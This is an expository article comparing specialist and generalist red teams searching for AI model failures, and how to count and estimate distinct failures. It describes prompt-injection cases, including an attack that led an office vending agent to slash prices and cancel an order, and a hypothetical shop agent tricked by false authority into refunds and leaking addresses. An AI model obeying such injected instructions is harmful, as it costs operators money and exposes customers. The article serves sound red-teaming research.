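# Specialist teams and single generalists in the search for AI model failures

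## Who searches for a model's failures, and how can the work be divided?

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to learn how it fails before its users or people who mean harm do. The attackers, who may be people or programs, are the red team, and the system they attack is the target model. Red teaming is a form of adversarial search, which is any deliberate attempt to find inputs or situations in which a system fails. For example, a tester might type trick questions into a chatbot, or a program might play Go repeatedly against another program to find positions that the other evaluates incorrectly.

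People searching for a model's failures have limited time, queries or money. They can give all of it to one generalist, who is free to look anywhere, or divide it among specialists, each of whom is confined to one part of the space of possible failures or is unusually good at searching that part. Which choice finds more failures for the same effort is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because real teams and individuals tend to differ in several ways at once.

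### What counts as a failure

A model fails when its behaviour breaks a standard that somebody has set for it, and there is no universal standard. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET (2024), the organisers of a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference used the model card, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave, as their standard and counted any significant violation of it as a flaw. Contestants also had to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

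The most familiar failure is a harmful answer. CSET's survey of red-teaming tools gives the example of a user who relies in court on false legal advice from a general chatbot and risks being fined. A refusal can also be a failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) counts it against a model when it refuses a legitimate request for security help.

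Agents, which are models that can act as well as talk, can fail by obeying the wrong person. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read during its work, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack of this general kind on an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. The attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

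Losing a game can also be a failure, if the model should have won. KataGo is a Go program that plays far above the level of human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by setting up positions in which KataGo blunders and loses a large ring-shaped group of stones. The same program loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo's play rather than by being better at Go.

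### Who looks for failures

Developers' own staff usually search first. They know the model, and they can test versions that can't be shared with outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. Developers also recruit outside experts. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, OpenAI has done so since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and it picks experts to suit the model. It chose natural scientists and cybersecurity specialists for GPT-4, and people with experience of misinformation and biased imagery for DALL-E 3. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues more strongly for outsiders, because finding many of the worst failures takes expertise in a field, a language or a region that no single internal team can fully supply. Microsoft is therefore building a network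 of specialists in such areas. Governments take part too. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announces joint work with US government bodies on adversarial testing methods, which the company compares to stress-testing airbags and brakes.

Nobody selects the members of a paid crowd to fill a particular gap in knowledge. The security company Gray Swan runs an Arena in which anyone can compete for money by breaking models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the company's total at 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a community of about 15,000 people, a new contest with $300,000 in prizes, and a Melbourne lawyer who was a star of the early contests. The crowd's make-up shifts as the targets change, though. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn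 that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for each valid and previously unreported flaw, attract a similar crowd. OpenAI's now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

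The newest searchers are models. GPT-Red, which attacked the vending machine, is a language model that OpenAI trained only to break other models and keeps separate from the models it deploys.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The program's policy is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For instance, KataGo's policy assigns a probability to every legal move on a given board. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game, and training aims for the policy with the highest expected reward per episode.

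A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in Go if a win is worth +1 and a defeat −1. In such a game, a fixed policy's exploitability is how much more an ideal opponent could win from it than from a perfect player. Nobody can compute that figure for Go. Training an adversary against a frozen copy of the target, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, gives only a lower bound, because a better adversary may still exist.

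Attacks on language models are only approximately zero-sum. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for causing a valid failure. It trains the defending models at the same time, and rewards them for resisting the attack and also completing their original task. If a defender resists the attack but fails its task, neither side gets its full reward. Without the task requirement, a defender could score well by refusing to do anything.

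### Four ways to spend forty hours

Suppose an online shop can pay for 40 hours of testing on its customer-service agent, which reads messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop could divide the hours in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | Who spends the 40 hours | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One generalist | One tester, free to look anywhere | |
| Copies of the generalist | Four testers with the same background and instructions, 10 hours each | The number of searchers |
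| Different searchers, no assignments | A fraud investigator, a security engineer, a consumer lawyer and a Polish-speaking tester, 10 hours each, all free to look anywhere | The mix of skills |
| Specialists with assigned areas | The same four, confined to refunds, hidden instructions, legal promises and conversations in Polish | The assignment |

A generalist working alone remembers what she has tried and can follow a weakness from one area into another, such as a refund trick that works only in Polish. But because of her habits, she may leave whole areas untested even after 40 hours of searching.

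Four copies of the same searcher have the same habits but don't share a memory. Each spends its first hour or two learning how the agent behaves and is likely to start with the same obvious tricks, so their findings overlap. If two of them find eight failures each and five are the same, the pair has found eleven different failures. In general, if Fᵢ is the set of failures that searcher i finds, the team's total is the size of the union F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ ∪ F₄, given some rule for deciding when two failures are the same. Copies are still useful when success depends heavily on luck, because each makes a fresh start.

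Different searchers should overlap less, provided that they look in different places because of their backgrounds. But the lawyer may well begin with refunds too, since anyone would try them first on a shop's agent.

Assigning areas prevents most of that overlap but creates other problems. If the refund system turns out to be solid, the fraud investigator will find very little in ten hours. Neither person is clearly responsible for the refund trick that works only in Polish, because it lies between their areas. And whoever sets the areas has to guess beforehand where the failures are.

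"Specialist" covers two things in this example. The fraud investigator has special skill in the third row of the table as much as in the fourth; only in the fourth does she have orders to stay with refunds. A shop could equally give assigned areas to four ordinary testers with no special skill at all. Actual red-teaming campaigns use both kinds of instruction. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and that more structured campaigns may specify the domains and the threat models beforehand. (A threat model describes the system, its likely weaknesses and the people who might trigger them.)

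### Why most comparisons do not isolate specialisation

Published comparisons seldom change one thing at a time, as each row of the table does. The specialist team usually has more members than the alternative, and often more total effort or more skill as well. Any of these differences could produce the team's advantage, even if specialisation had no effect.

Effort is the easiest of these to overlook. *COHORT* (2026) gives an example from a defensive task, in which a team of AI agents with separate roles devises fixes for attacks on simulated company networks. The team's fixes worked 46.7% of the time, against 10.7% for a single agent, but each cost $0.47, against $0.09. The single agent could therefore have made five attempts for the cost of one team attempt, and if those five were independent, at least one would have worked about 43% of the time. This estimate is rough, and the experiment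 also contains evidence against it, since over repeated attempts the single agent's cumulative success rate levelled off at about 28% and the team's at about 52%. Dividing the roles may well have helped, but the ratio of more than four to one between the success rates is a poor measure of how much.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) removed part of this advantage in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They gave a three-role team and a single agent, both built on the same small language model, an equal number of model calls to improve their prompts. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance, and the team still used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The team's planner, executor and critic split the steps of one job between them. Specialists who each search a different area might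 still gain from the division, so the experiment is better evidence that comparisons should count calls than that specialists don't help.

Differences in skill can distort a comparison between one attacker and several just as badly. OpenAI tested GPT-Red and human red-teamers on a fixed set of prompt-injection scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them while the humans succeeded in 13%. One attacker model beat a group of people, but OpenAI had trained that model with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, and nobody equalised the two sides' effort. The result is evidence of GPT-Red's strength, but it doesn't settle whether one attacker is better than several.

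A small experiment by Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, has nearly all of these problems. They used automated agents to search for prompt-injection attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One enhanced agent found five attacks, all of one type. A group of three simpler agents with different settings found two attacks of two types. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that groups find fewer but more varied attacks, but the enhanced agent was already a better searcher than the simpler ones. Both of the group's attacks also came from the same member, so the variety did not come from combining different agents.

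They also ran a simple agent alone for 180 seconds, the same total time as the group's three runs of 60 seconds, and it found nothing. This is much closer to a fair test, but it used only one random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. Elsewhere in the study, changing only the seed moved the number of security alerts between 0 and 16. When Bhatt and colleagues enlarged the group, they gave every new agent its own 60 seconds, so a hundred agents had a hundred times the running time of one. Even so, the number of attack types stopped growing at four, with about 20 agents.

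A fair comparison gives each arrangement the same total hours, queries, training steps or money. The shop's 40 hours would have to include the time someone spends drawing up the areas and weeding out duplicate reports. The searchers also need equal skill at the start, which is easiest to achieve by using the same people in both arrangements or assigning people at random. After that, only the assignment should differ, with four similar testers roaming freely in one arrangement and four covering an area each in the other. If the tester on refunds becomes unusually good at testing them by her eighth hour, that improvement is a benefit of specialisation and belongs in the result. The whole comparison also has to run more than once, because results can vary between runs, as Bhatt and colleagues' seeds show.

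Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, came close to isolating the effect of the assignment. They used one attacker model and changed only its instructions, which named a broad kind of harm, a narrower kind, or one specific harm. Across 20,812 usable attacks on five target models, the success rate was 18.3% with the broad instructions, 16.1% with the intermediate ones and 17.3% with the most specific.

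The averages combine opposite patterns. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions did best, at 22.7% against 20.7% for the broad ones. For harms to people's autonomy, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% as the instructions narrowed. The most heavily guarded model showed a sharper drop on physical harm, from 13.9% to 5.3%, apparently because naming a severe harm outright triggered refusals. A narrow assignment can evidently help or hurt, depending on how well defended the assigned area is. Feffer and colleagues did not pool several narrow searchers and count the distinct failures they found together. A narrow searcher with a low success rate could still be worth having on a team if it finds failures the others would miss.

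### Finding failures and becoming robust

People search for failures partly to fix them, and the literature often conflates two measures of a search's success. These are the number of distinct failures it finds and the target's robustness, or how well the target withstands attack after its developers train it on those failures. A search can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

After Wang and colleagues published their attack on the Go program KataGo, its developer added positions based on the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. They then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%. They also ran nine rounds of training in which the defender learned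 to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat the defender. The final defender reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games against it with another variant of the ring-shaped trap. The nine rounds can be counted as exposing a series of different failures or as repeatedly exposing a single failure that was never fixed.

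The result of a robustness test therefore depends heavily on who attacks the model after it has been fixed. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were new to the model, but it had already trained against this attacker's methods. In Go, success against a familiar attacker did not carry over to newly trained opponents. For the shop, testing against a new attacker would mean fixing every failure found in the 40 hours and then hiring a tester who had no part in that work. A team of specialists might find more failures, but fixing them might not make the agent any harder for the new tester to break if most were rare. Fixing a shorter list that included the agent's one common weakness could do more good.

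## When do two failures count as different?

Comparing searchers by the number of distinct failures they find requires a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same failure. Without one, a searcher can raise the total by rewording a single success. The same problem affects cost figures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides the money spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which are attacks that unlock many kinds of forbidden answer. It warns that spending figures alone don't separate distinct jailbreaks from minor variants of one. If testers spend $1,000 finding one jailbreak and then write 99 variants for almost nothing, the average cost falls to about $10, even though an attacker starting from scratch would still need the $1,000 search.

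Researchers mostly tell failures apart by the fix each one needs, its cell in a grid of failure types, the words of the attack, or the attack's embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the attack's meaning. The table applies all four rules to five reports about the online shop's customer-service agent. The last two columns use assumed but plausible cutoffs for how similar two messages must be to count as the same.

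| Report | What happened | Fix needed | Grid cell | Word group | Embedding group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | A tester claims to be the shop's manager and gets a refund for a coat that nobody sent back | Check for a return | Refund, false authority | A | A |
| Reworded coat | The same request works in quite different words | Check for a return | Refund, false authority | B | A |
| Wrong card | The false manager has the refund for a returned coat paid to a stranger's card | Check who owns the card | Refund, false authority | C | A |
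| Address | The coat message, with one phrase changed, gets a customer's home address | Restrict order lookups | Privacy, false authority | A | B |
| Polish coat | A Polish translation of the coat message gets the refund | Check for a return | Refund, false authority | D | C |
| **Distinct failures** | 5 if every report counts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Counting by fix and counting by embedding both give three distinct failures, but they differ on which failure is a repeat. When counting by fix, the Polish message is a repeat and the wrong card is new, while counting by embedding gives the reverse.

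### Counting by fix

Software security has the most settled rule. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws should get separate numbers if developers can fix each independently. If one error occurs only when another has already occurred, the two count as one vulnerability. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, and so do two issues when an assigner can't tell whether they are independently fixable. Bug bounties need a similar rule to decide which reports are new.

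This rule works for the shop because its three fixes are ordinary checks in the software around the model. It is much harder to apply when the fix is to retrain the model. Training on the coat message might stop every message from a false manager or only that wording, and the only way to find out is to train the model and attack it again. The number of failures then depends on how well the training generalises.

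Even in ordinary software, it can be unclear whether the insecurity left by a partial fix is a new vulnerability or part of the old one, and the CVE Program lets assigners decide. It is similarly unclear whether variants of the ring-shaped trap used against KataGo are new failures or the same one.

### Counting cells in a grid

A grid avoids the need to know the cause. Its designer lists types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and a judge, usually another language model, assigns each attack to a cell. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use 14 harms and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring attack, where the score is a judge model's probability, from 0 to 1, that the target's answer is unsafe. Two measures follow:

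- Coverage = filled cells ÷ all cells
- QD-Score = the sum of the best score in each filled cell (QD stands for quality-diversity)

Suppose the shop's grid has four harms and five styles, which makes 20 cells. The five reports fill two of them, so coverage is 10%. If the best refund attack scores 0.9 and the address attack scores 0.7, the QD-Score is 1.6. Another searcher with one attack in each of five cells, all scoring 0.4, would have a coverage of 25% and a QD-Score of 2.0. She would do better on both measures even though, by the judge's scores, each of her attacks probably failed.

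Wang, Xue and colleagues set no minimum score for filling a cell, so a cell can count as filled even if its best score is low. Against one target model, Gemma-2-9B, their method reached 98% coverage with a QD-Score of 93.9. The average best score across the roughly 151 filled cells was therefore about 0.62, so 98% coverage does not mean that the method confirmed 98% of failure types.

A grid also does not record differences between failures in the same cell. The wrong card and the unreturned coat share a cell, though the shop would have to fix them separately. A grid can also count one flaw twice. If the Polish tester had told a sad story instead of claiming authority, the grid would have counted a new failure, even though the same check for a return would stop it. Coarser grids fill up sooner. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*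 (2025) scores coverage over six threat categories, so one success in each is enough for a full score. It therefore also reports the number of unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time.

Coverage doesn't measure how evenly the finds are spread, which matters if a searcher has 500 successes in one cell and one in each of the others. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures the spread with the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two finds drawn at random belong to different categories. If pₖ is the share of finds in category k, the index is 1 − Σpₖ². Four of the shop's five reports are in one cell and one is in another, so its index is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The index depends mostly on the most common categories, so *ASPIRE* also uses Shannon entropy, which is more sensitive to finds in rare ones.

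The most serious problem with using a grid to compare searchers is that it favours those trained on it. Wang, Xue and colleagues give their attacker a target cell and reward it when the judges agree that it has hit that cell. The same judges then fill in the grid for the final score. The attacker can therefore learn what these judges label as slang or role play, whether or not a person would agree. A rival that never saw the labels gets no credit for variety within a cell or for a kind of attack that the grid's designer didn't think of.

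Wang, Xue and colleagues checked part of this by having a different model relabel the attack styles. Their method's QD-Score against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 102.2 to 96.2, but it still beat the alternatives on all three targets, so its advantage doesn't come from how one model labels the styles. However, they kept the same 11 styles, harm categories and scores for unsafe answers. The check therefore can't show how the methods would compare on a grid someone else had drawn, which they leave to future work.

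Human teams can benefit in the same way without any training. If the shop assigns each of four specialists one row of the grid and then measures coverage on that grid, the specialists will rarely leave a row empty, while a generalist who has never seen the rows easily might. Some of the specialists' lead would come from knowing the scoring categories. A fairer test would give the generalist the grid too, or score everyone on categories chosen independently of the assignments.

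One way to avoid the problem is to do without a fixed grid. The search in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks as it runs, by how similar their texts are. Nobody has to guess the types beforehand, but the groups are only as good as the similarity measure.

### Comparing words and embeddings

The simplest such measure is word overlap. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, measures how many of a text's short runs of words also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other attacks in the collection as the references, so a high value means the attacks repeat one another. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 − self-BLEU as its main diversity score, to match earlier work on automated red teaming.

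Changing one word in the middle of a ten-word message leaves seven of its nine pairs of adjacent words intact. Word overlap therefore counts the coat message and the address message as near-copies, although one costs the shop money and the other exposes a customer. It counts the Polish translation as entirely new. Self-BLEU takes little compute and needs no judge, but a searcher can improve its score by swapping in synonyms.

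Embeddings are lists of numbers meant to represent a text's meaning rather than its wording. The distance between two embeddings is usually the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it should be close to 0 for texts with similar meanings. But attacks on the same subject can be close together even if they exploit different weaknesses. Wang, Xue and colleagues object that attacks far apart in wording or embedding need not differ in style or in the harm they cause.

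*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Tava trained one attacker model against one defender in three separate runs, rewarding only success, and had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 forbidden requests after every update. The share of first attempts that succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%, while the average distance between attacks on the same request fell by 36–40%, from about 0.23 to 0.14. This fall in distance is evidence of mode collapse, the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat one kind of successful attack.

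Some of that loss may come from how distance was measured. Longer texts had smaller distances between them even before training, and the attacks got longer during training, roughly doubling in length in two of the runs. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to 28–33%, so the attacks did become less varied, but by less than the headline figure.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families of strategy, such as role play or hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. In two of the runs, average embedding distance fell by almost the same amount, 36% and 38%, so by that measure alone the two attackers look equally narrow. But hypothetical framing made up 79% of the final successes in one run and 32% in the other, where three more families were also well represented. The family labels are a rough guide, because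 they come from the same embedding model and no person checked them.

Counting distinct failures by distance also requires a cutoff. Tava treated attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates, which flagged only 13–21% of what the trained attackers wrote. Tava notes that paraphrases of a single template can score below that cutoff. A team that deduplicates this way could therefore report dozens of distinct attacks that are all variations on one idea.

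All of these measures are based on the attacker's prompts. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the variety of the target's unsafe answers, to find out whether many bad outputs are many failures or one failure repeated. This is arguably more useful to a developer who cares about harm to users, since ten prompts that produce the same bad answer may matter less than two different bad answers.

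### Estimating what nobody has found

A discovery curve helps testers decide whether to keep testing, which they can't do from a count of distinct failures alone. It plots the number of distinct failures found so far against the hours, queries or attempts spent, and it flattens as new failures become harder to find. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots a related curve for AI agents, showing the share of harmful tasks on which at least one attack has worked after a given number of strategies. Such a curve can show that two red-teaming methods with the same final success rate needed different numbers of strategies to reach it.

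Even with a firm rule for counting flaws, one search can miss many that repeated searches would find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover 95 real software flaws, each with its own CVE number. On average, one pass by a model found 68% of the flaws that it found over four identical passes. The model and its instructions stayed the same, so only chance and the extra effort account for the gain.

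Ecologists have long had to estimate how many species they have missed, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing. The paper deals with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to break it. Each input is like a trapped animal, and its route through the program's code is its species. Species caught only once are the most informative. If they account for a large share of the animals caught, there are probably many more species left to find.

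The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. I. J. Good published it in 1953, from work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If a search has produced n finds, counting repeats, and f₁ failures have turned up exactly once, then:

chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁ / n

If ten of 50 reports describe failures that nobody else reported, about one in five further reports should describe a new failure.

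In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing library in 12 hours. By then, 447 routes had come up exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of finding a new route. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery, which the fuzzer normally displays, was a much worse guide to this chance because it could swing by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

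Estimating the total number of routes is harder. Böhme used a formula called Chao1, which adds roughly f₁² / 2f₂ to the number already found, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Applied to the figures, the formula gives a total of about 6,400 routes at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the 24-hour estimate. Böhme found that these estimates generally improve as testing goes on, but a similar error would be easy to make in a red-teaming campaign that lasts a few days.

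The theory behind Good-Turing assumes that every find is an independent draw from the same distribution, but people don't search like that. A tester who gets one refund will try for another. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem by McAllester and Ortiz: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N draws is off by no more than 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N). At 95% confidence, that is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 finds and about 74 points for 50, which is too wide to be useful to a red team with 50 reports. The usual error should be smaller than this worst case.

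The estimate also depends on the counting rule. The table of five reports has one singleton when failures are counted by grid cell, two by fix and three by word overlap, so the estimated chance that the next report is new is 20%, 40% or 60%. Five reports are far too few for a real estimate, but the effect persists in larger samples. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that leaving paraphrases unmerged inflates the number of singletons, which makes a search look less complete than it is.

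False reports have the same effect. The security company Snyk (2026) had Claude review the same code five times with the same prompt. Of the 161 distinct findings not on Snyk's reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Because half the findings appeared only once, a sixth run would very likely produce new ones. But Snyk had not confirmed these findings, and the accompanying paper, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), describes how a model can mistake code that only looks vulnerable for an exploitable flaw. A discovery curve built on unchecked reports may never flatten, because a model can keep reporting flaws that don't exist.

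Another limit of Good-Turing estimates is that they apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, as Böhme notes. This matters a great deal for a single searcher, because a generalist who has stopped finding new failures may have run out of ideas before finding all of the agent's failures. If she speaks no Polish, her curve can go flat without including any Polish-language failures.

### Why overlap misleads for specialists

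With two searchers, their overlap gives another estimate. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures that the two searchers find, and m is the number that both find, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one searcher finds 30 failures and another finds 20, with 10 in common. The first searcher also found half of the second's 20, which suggests that the first found about half of all the failures. The total is then about 60. Together they have found 40 distinct failures, so about 20 remain.

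That reasoning works only if one searcher finding a failure doesn't change how likely the other is to find it. Specialists break this condition on purpose. The table shows three pairs of searchers. In each pair, one searcher finds 30 failures and the other finds 20, in an agent that actually has 60.

| Pair | Shared | Distinct found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Really remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
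| Two testers with the same habits | 18 | 32 | 33 | 1 | 28 |
| Two independent testers | 10 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Two specialists in different areas | 2 | 48 | 300 | 252 | 12 |

The specialists have found the most failures, but their search looks the least complete under the formula. Their findings overlap little because they looked in different places, and a small overlap leads to a very high estimate of the failures still hidden. The testers with the same habits have found the fewest failures, yet their search appears almost finished. Chapman's formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, a common correction for small samples, still gives an estimated total of 216 for the specialists.

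Software engineers have long known about this weakness. Eick and colleagues used the method on inspections in which several people read the same design document for defects. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts, they studied 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later used documents seeded with 15 to 29 known defects, so they could compare the estimates with a true total. According to Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, the method breaks down when inspectors are not independent, and every such estimate rests on an assumption the data can't test.

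More elaborate versions relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types, according to whether they allow bugs to differ in how easy they are to find and testers to differ in skill. These versions help with a mixed crowd, but they don't capture a fraud investigator who is excellent at refunds and poor at Polish, because her chance of finding a bug depends on how well the bug matches her skills.

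The same problem may arise with AI auditors. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that estimates the completeness of a security audit done by a language model, treating each of several audit "lenses" as a separate capture. If each lens directs the model to a different kind of flaw, some of the low overlap comes from the audit's design, not from the number of flaws left.

A sound estimate would require giving up much of the division of labour. *Transparent Combination of Expert and Measurement Data for Defect Prediction* (2014) suggests that accurate results require at least four testers to test the same part of a product independently, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives the same minimum for inspectors. If the shop did this in all four areas, each tester would spend two and a half hours in every area, and nobody would be a specialist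 any more. A smaller change would be to keep the specialists and send one other tester into each area for a couple of hours, without showing her the specialist's list. The shop could then make a rough estimate for each area and add the four together, though the total would still omit failures that lie between areas.

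## When should specialists find more than a generalist, in theory?

The main reason to use specialists is that their findings overlap little, although this also makes estimates of what they have missed unreliable. If two searchers miss different failures, each can find some that the other misses. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives a formula for the benefit of combining two ways of finding software faults. The formula applies equally well to a red team, because it needs only each searcher's chance of missing each failure.

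### Why a second search finds less

Let a(x) be the probability that a searcher misses failure x in one search of a fixed length, such as ten hours. The average of a(x) over all failures, E[a], is the share of failures the searcher should expect to miss.

If she misses half the failures in one search, it is tempting to conclude that two searches would miss only a quarter. That is true only if all the failures are equally hard for her to find. Suppose she searches twice, starting afresh each time. She misses failure x both times with probability a(x)², and the average of those squares is:

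E[a²] = E[a]² + Var(a)

Var(a), the variance of a, measures how much her chance of missing a failure differs from one failure to the next. It can't be negative, so the simple calculation is either right or too optimistic. The failures left after her first search are mostly ones she is bad at finding, and she will be just as bad at it the second time.

If someone else does the second search, with miss probabilities b(x), the chance that both miss a failure is on average:

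E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the two searchers tend to have trouble with the same failures, and negative when one tends to find easily what the other finds hard.

Littlewood and colleagues adapted this mathematics from research on design diversity, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions will fail independently. In experiments, the versions tended to fail together. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a flight-control system, where landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in calm weather. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Members of a red team can likewise miss the same failures, even if they never speak to one another, because some failures are harder to find than others.

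### Two specialists against a generalist

Suppose the online shop's agent has 100 failures, of which 50 involve refunds and 50 involve hidden instructions. In a ten-hour search, the fraud investigator misses each refund failure with probability 0.2 and each hidden-instruction failure with probability 0.8. For the security engineer, these probabilities are reversed. A generalist misses each failure with probability 0.5. Any of the three, searching alone, would find 50 failures on average. The table shows the expected total number of failures found after each further ten-hour search. Its last row adds a better generalist, who misses each failure with probability 0.4.

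| Who searches | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | 4 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigator every time | 50 | 66 | 74 | 79 |
| Generalist every time | 50 | 75 | 88 | 94 |
| Investigator and engineer in turn | 50 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Better generalist every time | 60 | 84 | 94 | 97 |

After two searches, the investigator working alone has missed about 34 failures, of which 2 are refund failures (50 × 0.2²) and 32 are others (50 × 0.8²). The investigator and the engineer together miss any given failure with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so they miss 16. The ordinary generalist misses 25. In the formula, E[a]E[b] is 0.25 for all three arrangements. The investigator's variance raises the average probability of a miss by 0.09, the specialists' negative covariance lowers it by 0.09, and the generalist's variance is zero.

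Total effort and average skill are the same in the first three rows, so their results differ only because of the pattern of what each searcher misses. That pattern has to be quite lopsided to make much difference. If the specialists' miss probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the pair would find 76 failures in two searches, barely more than the ordinary generalist's 75.

The better generalist ties the specialists at 84 after two searches and leads them after one or three. An organization that can train or hire such a person doesn't need the pair of specialists. Software engineers have had a similar argument about design diversity. Popov and Strigini report in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that opponents say better engineering of a single version would bring similar benefits with less cost and complexity, while supporters reply that nobody has proved this. Littlewood, Popov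 and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* that there is clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more.

The one general guarantee comes from Littlewood and colleagues, who prove that if two methods are equally good when used twice, using each of them once beats using either of them twice, unless they have identical strengths. If a and b are the two methods' probabilities of missing a given failure, the average of (a − b)² over all failures can't be negative, so 2E[ab] ≤ E[a²] + E[b²]. The mixed pair therefore misses no more than the average of the two repeated searches. This result shows that a second specialist is better than more of the first, but not that two specialists are better than a generalist.

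The formula also assumes that, for any given failure, one search's result doesn't affect the next. A real generalist would remember her first ten hours and try something else in the second ten, so she might well find more than 75. Specialists who share what they learn could also find more than the formula gives for them.

So far, the specialists have been free to look anywhere. If the shop orders each of them to stay in her own area, she will miss everything outside it. The pair then misses a refund failure whenever the investigator does. For the order to help, the investigator must use the extra time to cut her miss probability on refunds from 0.2 to below 0.16, and the engineer must do the same for hidden instructions. That seems achievable, but an assignment that doesn't improve the specialists' work in their own areas makes the team worse.

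### Failures outside everyone's area

The example has assumed that every failure falls within a specialist's area. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 failures involve refunds, 40 involve hidden instructions and 20 occur only in Polish, and that each specialist misses a Polish failure with probability 0.95. Together the specialists find about 67 of the 80 failures in their own areas but only about 2 of the 20 in Polish, for a total of about 69. The ordinary generalist still finds 75 in two searches.

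The specialists' covariance is still negative, at about −0.04, so a negative covariance doesn't guarantee that they will find more failures than a generalist. With these miss probabilities, they find fewer once more than about 12 of the 100 failures lie outside both areas.

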